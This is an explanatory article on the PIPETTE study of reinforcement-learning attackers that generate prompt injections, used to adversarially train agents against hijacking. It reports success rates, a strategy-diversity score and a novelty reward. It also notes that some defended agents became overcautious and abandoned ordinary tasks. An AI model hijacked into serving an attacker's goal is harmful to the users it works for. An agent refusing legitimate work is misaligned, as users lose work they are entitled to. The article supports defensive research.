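In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The article was based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections.

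Both methods attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each method's injections. They tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither had seen, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the results for the researchers' own attack method.

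| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four cases. However, two of those three differences amount to only one or two of the 40 tasks, each of which accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, is suggestive but could still be partly due to chance. According to Zorz, the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks.

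The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training on PISmith's attacks made an agent easier to hijack than it would have been without training.

He et al. think that PISmith reused a few strategies on many tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that its method could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

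To measure repetition of strategies, He and colleagues first have a language model read each successful injection and explain, without mentioning the particular task, how it diverts the agent. One explanation might be that the injection pretends the user's task is already finished. Another might be that it presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own to-do list. The program turns each explanation into an embedding and looks for a small "dictionary" of basic strategies from which it can rebuild them all. It does this by minimising

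½ × (rebuilding error)² + α × (total weight on dictionary entries)

The second term penalises explanations that need many entries, and α sets the strength of that penalty. An injection that combines the two strategies above needs no new entry, because the program can rebuild the injection's explanation from the two existing entries.

To judge a new injection, the program finds the dictionary entries that best match the injection's explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the way the injection works, and the program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1 to give the Explainability Score. The score should be close to 1 for a familiar strategy in new words and close to 0 for an unfamiliar strategy.

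He and colleagues built a new dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successful injections so far, and measured how well each one explained ChatInject, a set of injections that imitate the formatting of chat messages. The score should keep rising if a method keeps discovering relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds.

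These results show that the collections stopped getting better at explaining ChatInject. They are less direct evidence of repetition, because a method could find many new strategies unrelated to imitating chat messages. A more direct test would check how well each method's early dictionary explains its own later attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the language model's ratings with human judgements, or shown that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker protection.

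Their own method, PIPETTE, gives its attacking model an additional reward:

extra reward = 1 − Explainability Score if the attack works, and 0 if it fails

A working attack that scores 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.1, while one that scores 0.2 gets 0.8. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary, so a strategy brings only a small bonus after the attacking model has used it. PIPETTE's scores on ChatInject reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Its attacks gave the best protection in all four cases.

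PIPETTE also produced the largest collection, with 8,299 successful injections on Qwen3-4B. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of size. Training on samples of the same size from each method would help separate them.

Some of the protection made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15% of these tasks, compared with 40% before. An agent that gives up whenever it reads something suspicious is hard to hijack but of little use, so He and colleagues developed a training method that teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The method rewards or penalises individual tokens as well as the final result. After training with this method on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B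 completed 65%, slightly more than before training.

The resulting agents also resisted attackers that could revise their prompts about 250 times per task. On GPT-OSS-20B, the more effective of two such attacks succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before training and 10% afterwards. The attacking model had only four billion parameters, so a stronger one might succeed more often. The three large collections of attacks all came from automatic methods. PIPETTE's training also included some simple pre-written injections at the start, but the study didn't test their effect separately. It is therefore unknown whether adding a few hundred varied hand-written prompts would have protected the agents better than adding as many automatic ones.
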